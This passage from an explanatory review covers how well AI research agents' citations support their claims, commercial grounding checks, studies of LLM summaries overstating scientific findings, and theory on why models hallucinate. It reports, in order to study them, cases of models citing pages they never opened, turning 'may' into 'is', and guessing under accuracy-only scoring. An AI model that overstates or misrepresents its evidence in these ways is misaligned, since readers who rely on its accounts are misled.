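More searching may make a model's cited claims less likely to be supported. Onweller and colleagues varied how many searches and other tool calls two models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of cited claims that were supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The share of links that worked and led to relevant pages stayed above 92%. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too much material, but they tested only two models.

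Some agents open few of the pages they cite. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett found in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, about a short paragraph, which are unlikely to include a study's limitations.

These audits mostly check nothing beyond the cited page. *Autonomous Research Agents*, an August 2026 survey, found no benchmark that covers every step from the claim to the citation, the passage and the reliability of the source.

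### How accurate the judges are

Nearly all these figures come from automatic judges, which also make mistakes. ALCE's entailment classifier agreed with human ratings about 85% of the time on citation recall and 78% on citation precision. Newer judges do better. Joren and colleagues used one to decide whether context was sufficient, and it was right on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. People agreed with 93% of the entailment judgments that Amani and colleagues checked.

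A judge with 93% accuracy is adequate for comparing systems but less so for flagging individual claims when most are supported. If one claim in ten lacks support, about 40% of the judge's flags are false alarms.

Some of a judge's apparent mistakes may be errors in the human labels. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, examined 50 cases where their judge disagreed with the human labels and attributed 28 to labels that were wrong or out of date.

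### Scores for developers

Several companies sell support scores as a service. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes an interface that takes an answer and a set of reference texts, which Google calls "facts", and returns an overall support score from 0 to 1, with citations for the individual claims. The interface treats each sentence as one claim and a partly correct sentence as ungrounded. Google's example is a sentence that names the company's founders correctly but dates its founding to 1975. Sentence 3 of the bridge answer would fail for a similar reason. The check takes less than half a second, so a chatbot can run it on every answer.

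The developer also sets a citation threshold, which defaults to 0.6. According to Google Cloud, a higher threshold gives fewer but stronger citations. Developers can label a reference text with its author, which the check takes into account. If Wikipedia is the author of a text that names Toronto as the capital of Ontario, then "Wikipedia cites that Toronto is the capital of Ontario" is grounded, but the same statement attributed to the government of Ontario is not.

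Google Cloud's *google.cloud.aiplatform v1.types.GroundingSupport* documents another interface, which gives a confidence score from 0 to 1 for each passage supporting a claim. Developers can't always count on getting these scores. In a forum post, *gemini‑2.0 suddenly drops confidenceScore when grounding with a data store ?*, a developer reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash had stopped returning scores such as 0.95 and 0.98, though a preview of the next version still returned them.

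*GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lists separate scores for support ("grounding") and relevance, each from 0 to 1 with its own threshold. Relevance here means that the answer addresses the user's question, whereas in Onweller and colleagues' audit it meant that the page was on the claim's topic. The filter needs a reference source and the user's query, according to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. If either score falls below its threshold, the user gets a preset message instead of the answer. AWS suggests a high threshold for customer-facing uses in finance, but warns that this blocks more answers.

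The company Contextual AI checks groundedness claim by claim. When its *Enable Groundedness Score* setting is on, the interface shows ungrounded claims in yellow. The setting is off by default.

All these scores compare an answer with whatever texts the developer supplies. A score of 0.9 from Google's interface therefore doesn't mean the answer has a 90% chance of being true.

### Sources that conflict

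Suppose a search finds all five trials from the earlier drug example, the one that reported a benefit and the four that found no effect. A score in the style of FActScore counts "the drug works" as supported if any document supports it, so the claim gets full marks. Liu and colleagues designed ConflictScore to catch this. It labels each claim against each document separately, as supported, contradicted or irrelevant. It then reports the share of claims that have both supporting documents $D^+$ and contradicting documents $D^-$, and the average over claims of

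$$\frac{|D^-|}{|D^+|+|D^-|}.$$

For the drug, this ratio is 4/5, or 0.8. On a test of 2,293 examples, the method detected 90% of the conflicts and correctly classified 98% of the examples without a conflict.

A document counts as supporting a claim even if it backs only part of the claim. A model can therefore avoid a bad score by writing that one trial found a benefit and four did not, because each trial supports part of that sentence. Models didn't do this much. On 100 contested questions, about 51% of GPT-5.4 Mini's claims had both supporting and contradicting documents, and asking it for a balanced answer lowered that only to 50%.

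The ratio weights all documents equally, so a large, careful trial counts the same as a small, poor one. It would also change if four websites reprinted the positive result, even though nobody had run another trial.

### Sources that copy one another

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language news articles had near-copies from another outlet. They then tested whether models count copies as separate confirmations, using false claims about invented people so that the models couldn't rely on memory. Each model read either one report or three identical reports from different outlets and judged whether the claim was true. In a third condition, the three reports came with a note that they were all reprints of one wire story. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted.

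| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as strong confirmation and ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note, but its acceptance rate fell too far. The rate should have returned to about 64%, because copies add no evidence. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the note would have led Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject true claims too.

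A simple remedy is to show the judge only one report from each group of copies. In a simulation with real articles, this cut the share of copied false claims that phi4 accepted from around 60% to 9%, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by only 2.4 percentage points. But the remedy depends on detecting the copies. A detector based on text similarity found 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of 200 articles that a language model had reworded. A second detector, which checks whether an article names any new people or places, detected most machine rewrites but only 17% of ordinary articles derived from the same source.

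Two reports from one source can also be partly independent. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a puzzle in which the correct probability can be computed exactly. Each report is right 65% of the time, and three reports from one source agree. If nothing else is known, the probability that they are right is about 0.86 when their errors are independent and 0.65 when they are pure copies. At the study's two intermediate levels of dependence, it is about 0.74 and 0.69.

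Telling a model to "count each source once" is correct only when the reports are pure copies. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction almost exactly in all 744 puzzles, and their answers moved further from the right probability. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction in that case, but better when the reports were copies.

Asking where each report got its information is more useful than counting reports. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) has a judge trace each cited page to its "evidence root" and requires at least two different roots. Two reporters who separately interviewed witnesses to the same event count as independent, but a newspaper and a blog that paraphrases it don't. A hundred pages repeating that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon might trace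 back to only a handful of roots, but the judge can find those roots only if the pages show where they got the claim, and many don't.

### A true claim without a source

More than 4,000 men built the Forth Bridge, but passages A, B and C don't mention them. A support score correctly marks that half of sentence 3 as unsupported, as it does the invented Dundee merchant. The score can't be used to tell a true claim whose evidence the search missed from a false one.

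Lack of support is still a warning sign. Amani and colleagues had a language model rate how factual each claim was, on a scale up to 5. ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 when the attached citation supported them, 3.33 when only an uncited search result did, and 2.84 when nothing did. The difference is modest, so deleting every unsupported claim would remove many true ones.

Some claims, such as a sum nobody has written down before, will never have a source to retrieve. According to The Stack, AWS's grounding check requires that an answer "does not contain new information" beyond the reference source. A correct sum could fail that check unless the source contained the working or the developer added a calculator's output to the source.

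### A claim that needs two passages

Sentence 2 of the bridge answer passes ALCE's check because the classifier reads A and C together. A program that checks one passage at a time would reject it. Joren and colleagues' cheaper judge has a similar problem because it splits long contexts into 1,600-token chunks and accepts the whole context if any one chunk is sufficient. It can therefore miss an answer whose halves fall in different chunks.

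Combining passages often takes knowledge that the passages don't contain. Rashkin and colleagues give an example with three films that run 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but a judge must also know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all the times refer to the cinema versions. Joren and colleagues don't let a judge infer that Bob was born in New York because his mother was. The conclusion does follow if the context adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

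Judges that read passages together can also accept conclusions that the combined passages don't support. Singha Roy and colleagues describe a report that cited evidence for three ways of making language models more efficient, then concluded that using all three would keep very large models fast. Each method had worked in particular settings, but no source had tested them together. Each can also add overhead, and their savings may overlap or cancel out. A judge that only checks whether each part has a citation will miss this problem.

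## Claims that say more than their source

A claim based on one good source can still say more than that source supports. The source backs part of the claim, but the claim covers more people, sounds more certain, or gives a cause where the source reported only a link.

### Scope, certainty and causation

In one trial, weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 milligrams of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, quote a summary by Llama 3.3 70B that calls the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omits the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, so its claim is broader than the trial's finding.

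Dropping a single word can make a claim more certain than its source. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology report that gave a chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone. Qwen3-8B's paraphrase attributed the space to the disease outright.

The third shift turns an association into a cause. According to another abstract in Peters and Chin-Yee's collection, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes among women who had previously had diabetes in pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but it is also a causal claim. Women with healthier habits may also differ in income or medical care, which could explain some of the lower risk.

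### How a matching topic hides the shift

Each altered sentence has the same subject and most of the same words as its source, so a judge that only checks the topic will pass it. Entailment classifiers should do better, but they also make mistakes. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) found that they often treat what someone said or believed as fact. Given a sentence about a man who expected cold weather on a trip, a classifier accepted statements that assumed the cold weather had come. It also gave the meaningless fragment "Bar is at" a high score because the words overlapped. *Faithful by Design* (2026) found only a weak correlation (0.30) between entailment scores and human ratings of faithfulness on clinical trial summaries, and the correlation was weakest for unsupported claims.

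A score that gives credit for partial support hides how many claims go beyond their source. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models answer questions from four medical guidelines and back each claim with an exact quotation. Claude Opus 5's quotations at least partly supported 97.7% of its claims but fully supported only 37.1%.

A strict score has the opposite problem, because most of the claims it flags aren't exaggerated. Usually the quotation left out a detail that the claim included, such as the week of pregnancy in which to start aspirin. When a program searched the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read, it found enough of the missing evidence to raise the share of fully supported claims to 85.1%. Of the 3,145 claims across the fourteen models that fell short of full support, only 420 overstated the strength of a recommendation (293), the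 population it covered (115) or a causal link (12). Those 420 were about 6% of all claims with quotations. The rate may be higher for summaries of single studies, since guidelines already spell out whom each recommendation covers.

### Peters and Chin-Yee's experiment

Peters and Chin-Yee tested ten models on 200 research abstracts, taking the 25 most recent as of December 2023 from each of eight journals. Four were leading medical journals, including *The Lancet*, and four were multidisciplinary, including *Nature* and *Science*. The models wrote 4,300 summaries of these abstracts and 600 of full medical articles.

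Two researchers coded each text's conclusion as "generalized" if it had at least one of these features, and as "restricted" otherwise:

- a generic, meaning a statement about a whole category with no number or quantifier, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events"
- a result in the present tense
- a recommendation to act

A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and mostly agreed with the original coding (kappa 0.79 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement). The coding mainly captures scope, so it picks up a change in certainty or causation only when one of these features changes too.

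The table shows the share of texts with generalized conclusions for the 100 medical abstracts. The last column compares each model's odds of a generalized conclusion with the abstracts' odds, after adjusting for the test conditions. For the four older models, this comparison also uses the other 100 abstracts. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25.

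| Text | Simple request | Request for accuracy | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – | 1 |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% | 1.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% | 1.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – | 2.3 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% | 3.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% | 2.6 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – | 2.6 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% | 9.0 |
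| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% | 39 |

With all the models combined, the odds of generalizing were twice those of the abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee count the last six models in the table as significantly more likely than the abstracts to generalize. ChatGPT-4.5 may not belong in that group, because its p-value was 0.047 and they had set a threshold of 0.025 to allow for multiple comparisons. Its results are also almost the same as those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they count among the models that did not exaggerate. The other five clearly belong. The models rarely narrowed a conclusion. Llama 3.3, for example, broadened 71 and narrowed two.

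Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that a model may react somewhat like a person told not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. Asking models to work step by step had no significant overall effect.

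The paper also reports that newer models generalized more than older ones. The rate rose from 51% to 89% for Llama, and from 19% to 31% and then 40% for Claude. But the GPT series rose and then fell, with ChatGPT-4.5 below GPT-4 Turbo. Training on human ratings may have caused the increases if raters prefer confident and widely applicable answers, though the experiment can't show that.

GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek summarized 100 medical articles that experts had already summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized conclusions. The models' odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). This odds ratio ranged from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to 29 for DeepSeek. Experts writing for doctors are a demanding comparison, and a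 university press office might have done worse than they did.

News coverage of the study also claimed more than its source. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were "five times more likely" than human experts to oversimplify, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. The comparison with humans used only 600 of those summaries, and none of them were by Llama. The "five times" figure is also an odds ratio, 4.85, which doesn't mean the models generalized five times as often. If the experts had generalized in 30% of their summaries, that ratio would put the models at about 68%, just over twice as often.

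### Is a broader summary a worse one?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the experiment measures departures from an abstract's wording and can't distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference. Abstracts are short and cautious by design, and readers expect a summary to explain what the findings mean. The discussion sections of scientific papers routinely generalize further than many of the summaries counted as errors.

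Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of this. They did not assess whether any generalization was warranted, and they note that generalizing is essential to science. But they reply that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get what the text says. That seems right for the dulaglutide summary, since a doctor could act on "effective and safe" without learning that the trial lasted 26 weeks.

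An abstract can also be a poor standard for judging a summary because it may itself claim too much. Of the 100 multidisciplinary abstracts, 88 already had a generalized conclusion, and a model that copied them would have made no errors by this measure. A faithful summary would also repeat any "spin" in the abstract, meaning a presentation that misleads readers about how well a treatment works. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, in which between 47% and 71% of the abstracts, depending on the field, contained spin.

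A careful generalization can be legitimate and useful, but it needs its own evidence. Extending a result from the people studied to people in general requires a representative sample, similar results in different groups, or a good reason to expect the effect to carry over. Replacing "may" with "does" requires consistent results from studies large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. A causal claim requires random assignment, or observational work that rules out the main alternatives. A single abstract rarely contains all this. A model that has the evidence from elsewhere could cite it so that readers can check the broader claim.

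### Tests on newer models

Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the models did not reliably produce the same generalizations. Grawitch calls this test of a single article anecdotal. Larger studies still find overstatement in recent models, though they measure it differently.

Belem and colleagues had models rewrite single sentences, and a language model judged which version sounded more certain. When asked to report a scientific finding as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 56% of cases and raised it in 32%. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed it in 70% and raised it in 50%. GPT-5.4 changed it in 46% but raised it in only 15%, so it weakened claims about twice as often as it strengthened them. By the same measure, human-written news versions of these findings changed the certainty in 24% of cases. People often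 disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain, so the individual verdicts are noisy.

Repeated paraphrasing can add to the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of radiology sentences more certain when it paraphrased them once, and 40% by the fifth successive paraphrase.

Singha Roy and colleagues call this problem "smoothing" when it occurs in long reports with many sources. They use one agent to search a report's cited documents for evidence that supports a conclusion, and another to search for limits and contradictions. A judge then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, and a score of 3 or more flags it as materially overstated. Across four sets of questions, the judge flagged 23–32% of conclusions by GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, 45–54% of those by Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% of those by Gemini Deep Research. The true rates may be lower, because a human annotator agreed with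 only 62% of the flags in a sample. Overstatement was more pronounced when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising, perhaps because it pushed the model to pick one.

A model can also state a limitation of the evidence and then ignore it. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* gives an example in which GPT-5 was asked whether surgery to fasten the shoulder blade in place improves arm function in people with muscular dystrophy. GPT-5 acknowledged that there were no randomized trials, only observational data, but answered "yes" rather than "no evidence".

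Current models have been tested less for causal exaggeration. In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (2024), models wrote headlines for abstracts that reported correlations, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least prone to present those correlations as causal.

### Possible fixes

Evidence is mixed on whether lowering the temperature helps. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that always taking the most likely token increased changes in certainty by 9% to 20%, mostly toward greater confidence. The studies used different models, tasks and measures, so both results may be right, but a low temperature is not a general remedy. Developers can also no longer set the temperature on some leading models.

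Peters and Chin-Yee also propose that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense, but they did not test whether this works. In a later survey, *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), 432 participants judged past-tense conclusions to apply less broadly than generic ones, and to be slightly more credible. But the past tense narrowed psychologists' readings about half a point more than laypeople's on a five-point scale, so it may help laypeople least, who most need it. Some participants also thought that "was effective" could mean the treatment no longer works.

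Most participants (64%) preferred "this study suggests that", and only 6% chose the bare generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, often on the grounds that it was clear and confident.

More specific instructions help. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty, the share of news rewrites that changed certainty fell from 64% to 42%. Increases and decreases in certainty also became about equally common.

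Singha Roy and colleagues got their best results by combining the full text of the cited documents with instructions to match claims to the evidence. The table shows the share of conclusions that were materially overstated.

| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

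An instruction to respect a study's limits can't do much if the model has read only a search excerpt that omits them.

Automatic checks can look for overstatement directly. *RIGOURATE* (2026) retrieves evidence from the body of a paper and scores how far a claim in the abstract or introduction exceeds it. Direct causal claims may still be hard to check, since *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) found that exaggeration detectors had the most trouble with them.

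### "The drug works"

A model that has read only the one successful trial may write "the drug works" every time, so resampling is unlikely to reveal the overclaim. Distance measures and lenient support scores would probably miss it too.

A strict entailment check is more likely to catch the overbroad claim if a program first spells out its scope, for example as "the drug speeds recovery in patients generally, at any usual dose", which the trial report doesn't entail. But someone has to decide what the short sentence means, and the survey suggests that a psychologist and a layperson would expand it differently. A search for limitations, like Singha Roy and colleagues', could also find the dose, the duration and the kinds of patients the trial excluded, if it covers the full report.

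A check for conflicting sources could flag the claim only if the system had also retrieved the four trials that found no effect. If it retrieved only the one trial, the best available fix is to narrow the claim to something like "in one trial, patients who took the drug recovered faster than those who took a placebo", which is true regardless of the other trials' results.

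## Whether a model can learn to say where its support ends

When a model writes "in one trial, patients recovered faster", the sentence states the limit of its evidence, so nobody has to detect it afterwards. Researchers disagree about how far training can teach models to write this way. A team from OpenAI and Georgia Tech blames tests that reward guessing and proposes scoring them differently. A second group proves that a program usually can't learn to detect falsehoods unless someone labels falsehoods for it. A third paper argues that nothing inside a language model marks what it doesn't know, so only an outside check can stop it from making things up.

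### Errors from imitating text

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* first proves that a base model, which has only learned to imitate text, will make errors even if its training text contains none. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities match that text reasonably well and that some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern.

The proof compares writing with sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid ones from the training text and half random but plausible errors. A language model can sort the pile if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of plausible errors. With $\mathcal{V}$ as the set of valid statements, the share of errors in the model's own writing is at least

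$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the probability that the model puts on statements above the threshold and the probability that the training text puts on them. Ordinary training keeps $\delta$ small.

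Spelling follows patterns, so a model can sort good spelling from bad and rarely misspells a word. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the training text never mentions a birthday, the model can sort right dates from wrong ones no better than chance, and $\mathrm{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is about 1/2. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the second term is tiny and the bound on errors is close to 1. The facts that appear exactly once matter because their share estimates how many facts the text leaves out altogether, as an earlier section explained.

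This result covers base models only. The paper points out that a program that answers from a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It escapes the bound because its $\delta$ is large. The paper calls a small $\delta$ a form of calibration, but $\delta$ concerns how well a model imitates text, not the confidence it states. A model that declines most birthday questions imitates text badly, but its stated confidence can still be well calibrated.

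The proof is also more about missing facts than false ones. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in an earlier version of this theory, a "fact" is anything the source documents can contain, true or not. That definition counts a correct sum that nobody has written down as a hallucination and the Great Wall myth as a fact. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors, but only by assuming that the training text has no errors. Real training text has errors, which can only add to the number a model makes.

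### Why guessing pays

The other half of the argument explains why errors survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at Agnes Thorley's birthday has about one chance in 365 of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores, so they end up favoring models that guess. Of the ten influential benchmarks the paper reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors.

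The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. If the model has a chance $q$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$q - L(1-q).$$

To make answering worthwhile only when $q$ is above some threshold $t$, we set this expression to zero at $q = t$ and solve for the penalty:

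$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

With this penalty, the average score for answering is $(q-t)/(1-t)$, which is positive exactly when $q > t$. For a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, and one with a 70% chance earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint.)

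In February 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested the idea on four leading models using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions about obscure facts (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows percentages of all questions. The shares of wrong and declined answers are derived from the published scores and may be off by a point or two because of rounding.

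| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard | Declined, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 | 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 | 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 | 46 |

The safeguard removed between a third and two-thirds of each model's errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When one point was deducted per error, the safeguard raised every model's score, with GPT-5's going from 0.05 to 0.28. The penalty also changes the ranking of the models without the safeguard, putting Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest accuracy of the four, ahead of GPT-5 and Grok 4.

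These results show that accuracy scores favor guessing, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from developers pursuing such scores, which is harder for outsiders to establish.

When the researchers stated the scoring in the question, the models declined more often as the stakes rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have done better by declining every question. A model with a good estimate of $q$ can use the penalty rule to decide whether to answer, but the rule doesn't provide that estimate. Newer models may have better estimates.

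### Learning from labelled errors

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study what a detector could learn in principle. They imagine a list of possible worlds, each of which makes some statements true and the rest false. The detector must judge a model without being told which world is real. It receives true statements one at a time, and it can check whether the model would produce any given statement. After each step it guesses whether the model would produce any false statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

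Researchers have proved that a detector given only true statements can succeed exactly when a learner could work out from those statements which world is real. Earlier work by Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown that a learner cannot do this for most collections of worlds.

A small example shows why. Suppose statements 1, 2, 3 and so on are all true in one possible world, while in each of the others only the statements up to some number are true. The model asserts them all. Suppose also that the detector keeps reading only statements 1 to 10. Those ten may be the only true statements, in which case the model is hallucinating, so the detector must eventually flag it. Then statement 11 appears, and the detector reads only 1 to 11 for a long time. It must eventually flag the model again, and then another true statement can appear. If all the statements are in fact true, this can go on forever,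 and the detector never stops flagging the model wrongly.

In the paper's own example, the true statements are the multiples of an unknown number. A detector can succeed here, contrary to what the paper says, because the greatest common divisor of the examples eventually equals that number. The theorem doesn't depend on this example.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that labelled errors solve the problem for every collection of worlds that can be listed. If statement 11 is false, an expert eventually labels it false, and the detector finds it among the model's statements. If the model makes no false statements, none of its statements will ever be labelled false.

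Both results are about certainty in the long run, which limits their practical relevance. The negative result doesn't rule out useful but imperfect detectors such as semantic entropy, which needs no labels. The positive result assumes that experts eventually label every possible statement, so the detector only has to wait until they label one of the model's errors. Users need a detector that can learn from some labelled errors to recognize new ones, which is harder. Trained probes can do this to some extent, but they often do worse on unfamiliar kinds of question.

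### The claim that models have no mark of ignorance

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the explanation based on incentives. Their target is the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. They argue as follows:

1. A transformer must always continue the text it is given.
2. Its internal representations record which words occur together, not what the words refer to.
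3. Where the training text is sparse, it fills the gap with something that fits the pattern.
4. It has no internal state that corresponds to "I don't know", so no reward can teach it when to stop.

They conclude that only a check outside the model can eliminate hallucination.

Their evidence comes from such a check, which they call a Licensing Oracle. It compares each proposed answer with a structured database and withholds any answer the database doesn't confirm. On questions about American rivers and about philosophers, it let no false answers through.

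The design nearly guarantees that result if the database is accurate. The same filter would work equally well if every error came from bad incentives, so its success is little evidence about where errors come from. It would also withhold true answers that the database lacks, such as Agnes Thorley's birthday if nobody had added the parish register. Ackermann and Emanuilov add that the model on its own kept giving false answers after prompts and further training that encouraged it to abstain. Its abstention was therefore imperfect, but that doesn't show that abstention can't be learned.

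The first premise does little to support their conclusion either, since "I don't know" is also a way of continuing a text. The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise, which they weaken by writing that a gap in the training text registers in the model as "a weak continuation signal". If weak signals accompany missing facts more often than familiar ones, training can teach a model to say "I don't know" when the signal is weak. They object that a rare fact and a missing one look alike from inside the model, but this would only make the signal unreliable, and it could still be useful.

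Models appear to have such signals. Earlier sections described features that respond to familiar names and probes that predict correctness from activations. Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA experiments offer another test, although they had a different purpose. The researchers gave GPT-5-mini the same questions twice, once plainly and once with an instruction to make its best guess if unsure.

| GPT-5-mini | Right | Wrong | Declined |
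|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, the model was right on 43% of those it chose to answer. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions in every 100 and got only about 6 of them right, or 9%, assuming its other answers stayed much the same. So the model had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. If it had no usable sign of what it didn't know, it would have declined questions more or less at random, and the two percentages would have been close.

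A willingness to decline does not seem to be enough. In the same figures, GPT-5-mini declined nearly two-thirds of the questions and was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

A weaker version of the structural thesis is easier to defend. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, argues that in the worst case no internal signal can certify that an answer is true, because truth depends on facts outside the model. For example, the training text repeats the Great Wall myth so often that the signal to continue is strong, and a model that declines only when the signal is weak will state it. Karpowicz adds that an outside check can establish support if someone first decides what counts as evidence.

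### Training models to state their confidence

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models judge their own answers using the P(True) score described earlier, and published the results as *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The same year, Stephanie Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence, using its actual accuracy as the target, according to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025).

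Later training can damage this ability. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reproduces a chart that OpenAI published in 2023, in which the GPT-4 base model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely match its accuracy. The match is worse after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards.

A model can also have a reasonable internal confidence and fail to express it. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, compare how decisively a model states a claim with how confident it is internally. Their measure would penalize a model for writing flatly that the Tannery Footbridge opened in 1908 if it gives 1908 in half its answers and 1911 in the other half. It would also penalize a model for writing "I'm not sure, but perhaps 1890" about the Forth Bridge if it always gives 1890. Models of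 the time did poorly on this measure.

This standard requires only that a model's words match its own confidence, so a model that states the Great Wall myth without hedging, and would do so every time, satisfies the standard.

Damani and colleagues trained for accuracy and stated confidence together. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Their method also has the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and subtracts a penalty when $q$ is far from the outcome:

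$$R = c - (q - c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one with full confidence earns −1. At a confidence of 0.5, they earn 0.75 and −0.25.

If the answer has a true chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best if it picks the answer most likely to be right and states that likelihood. Rewarding calibration alone would not achieve this, because a model could be perfectly calibrated by deliberately giving wrong answers with zero confidence.

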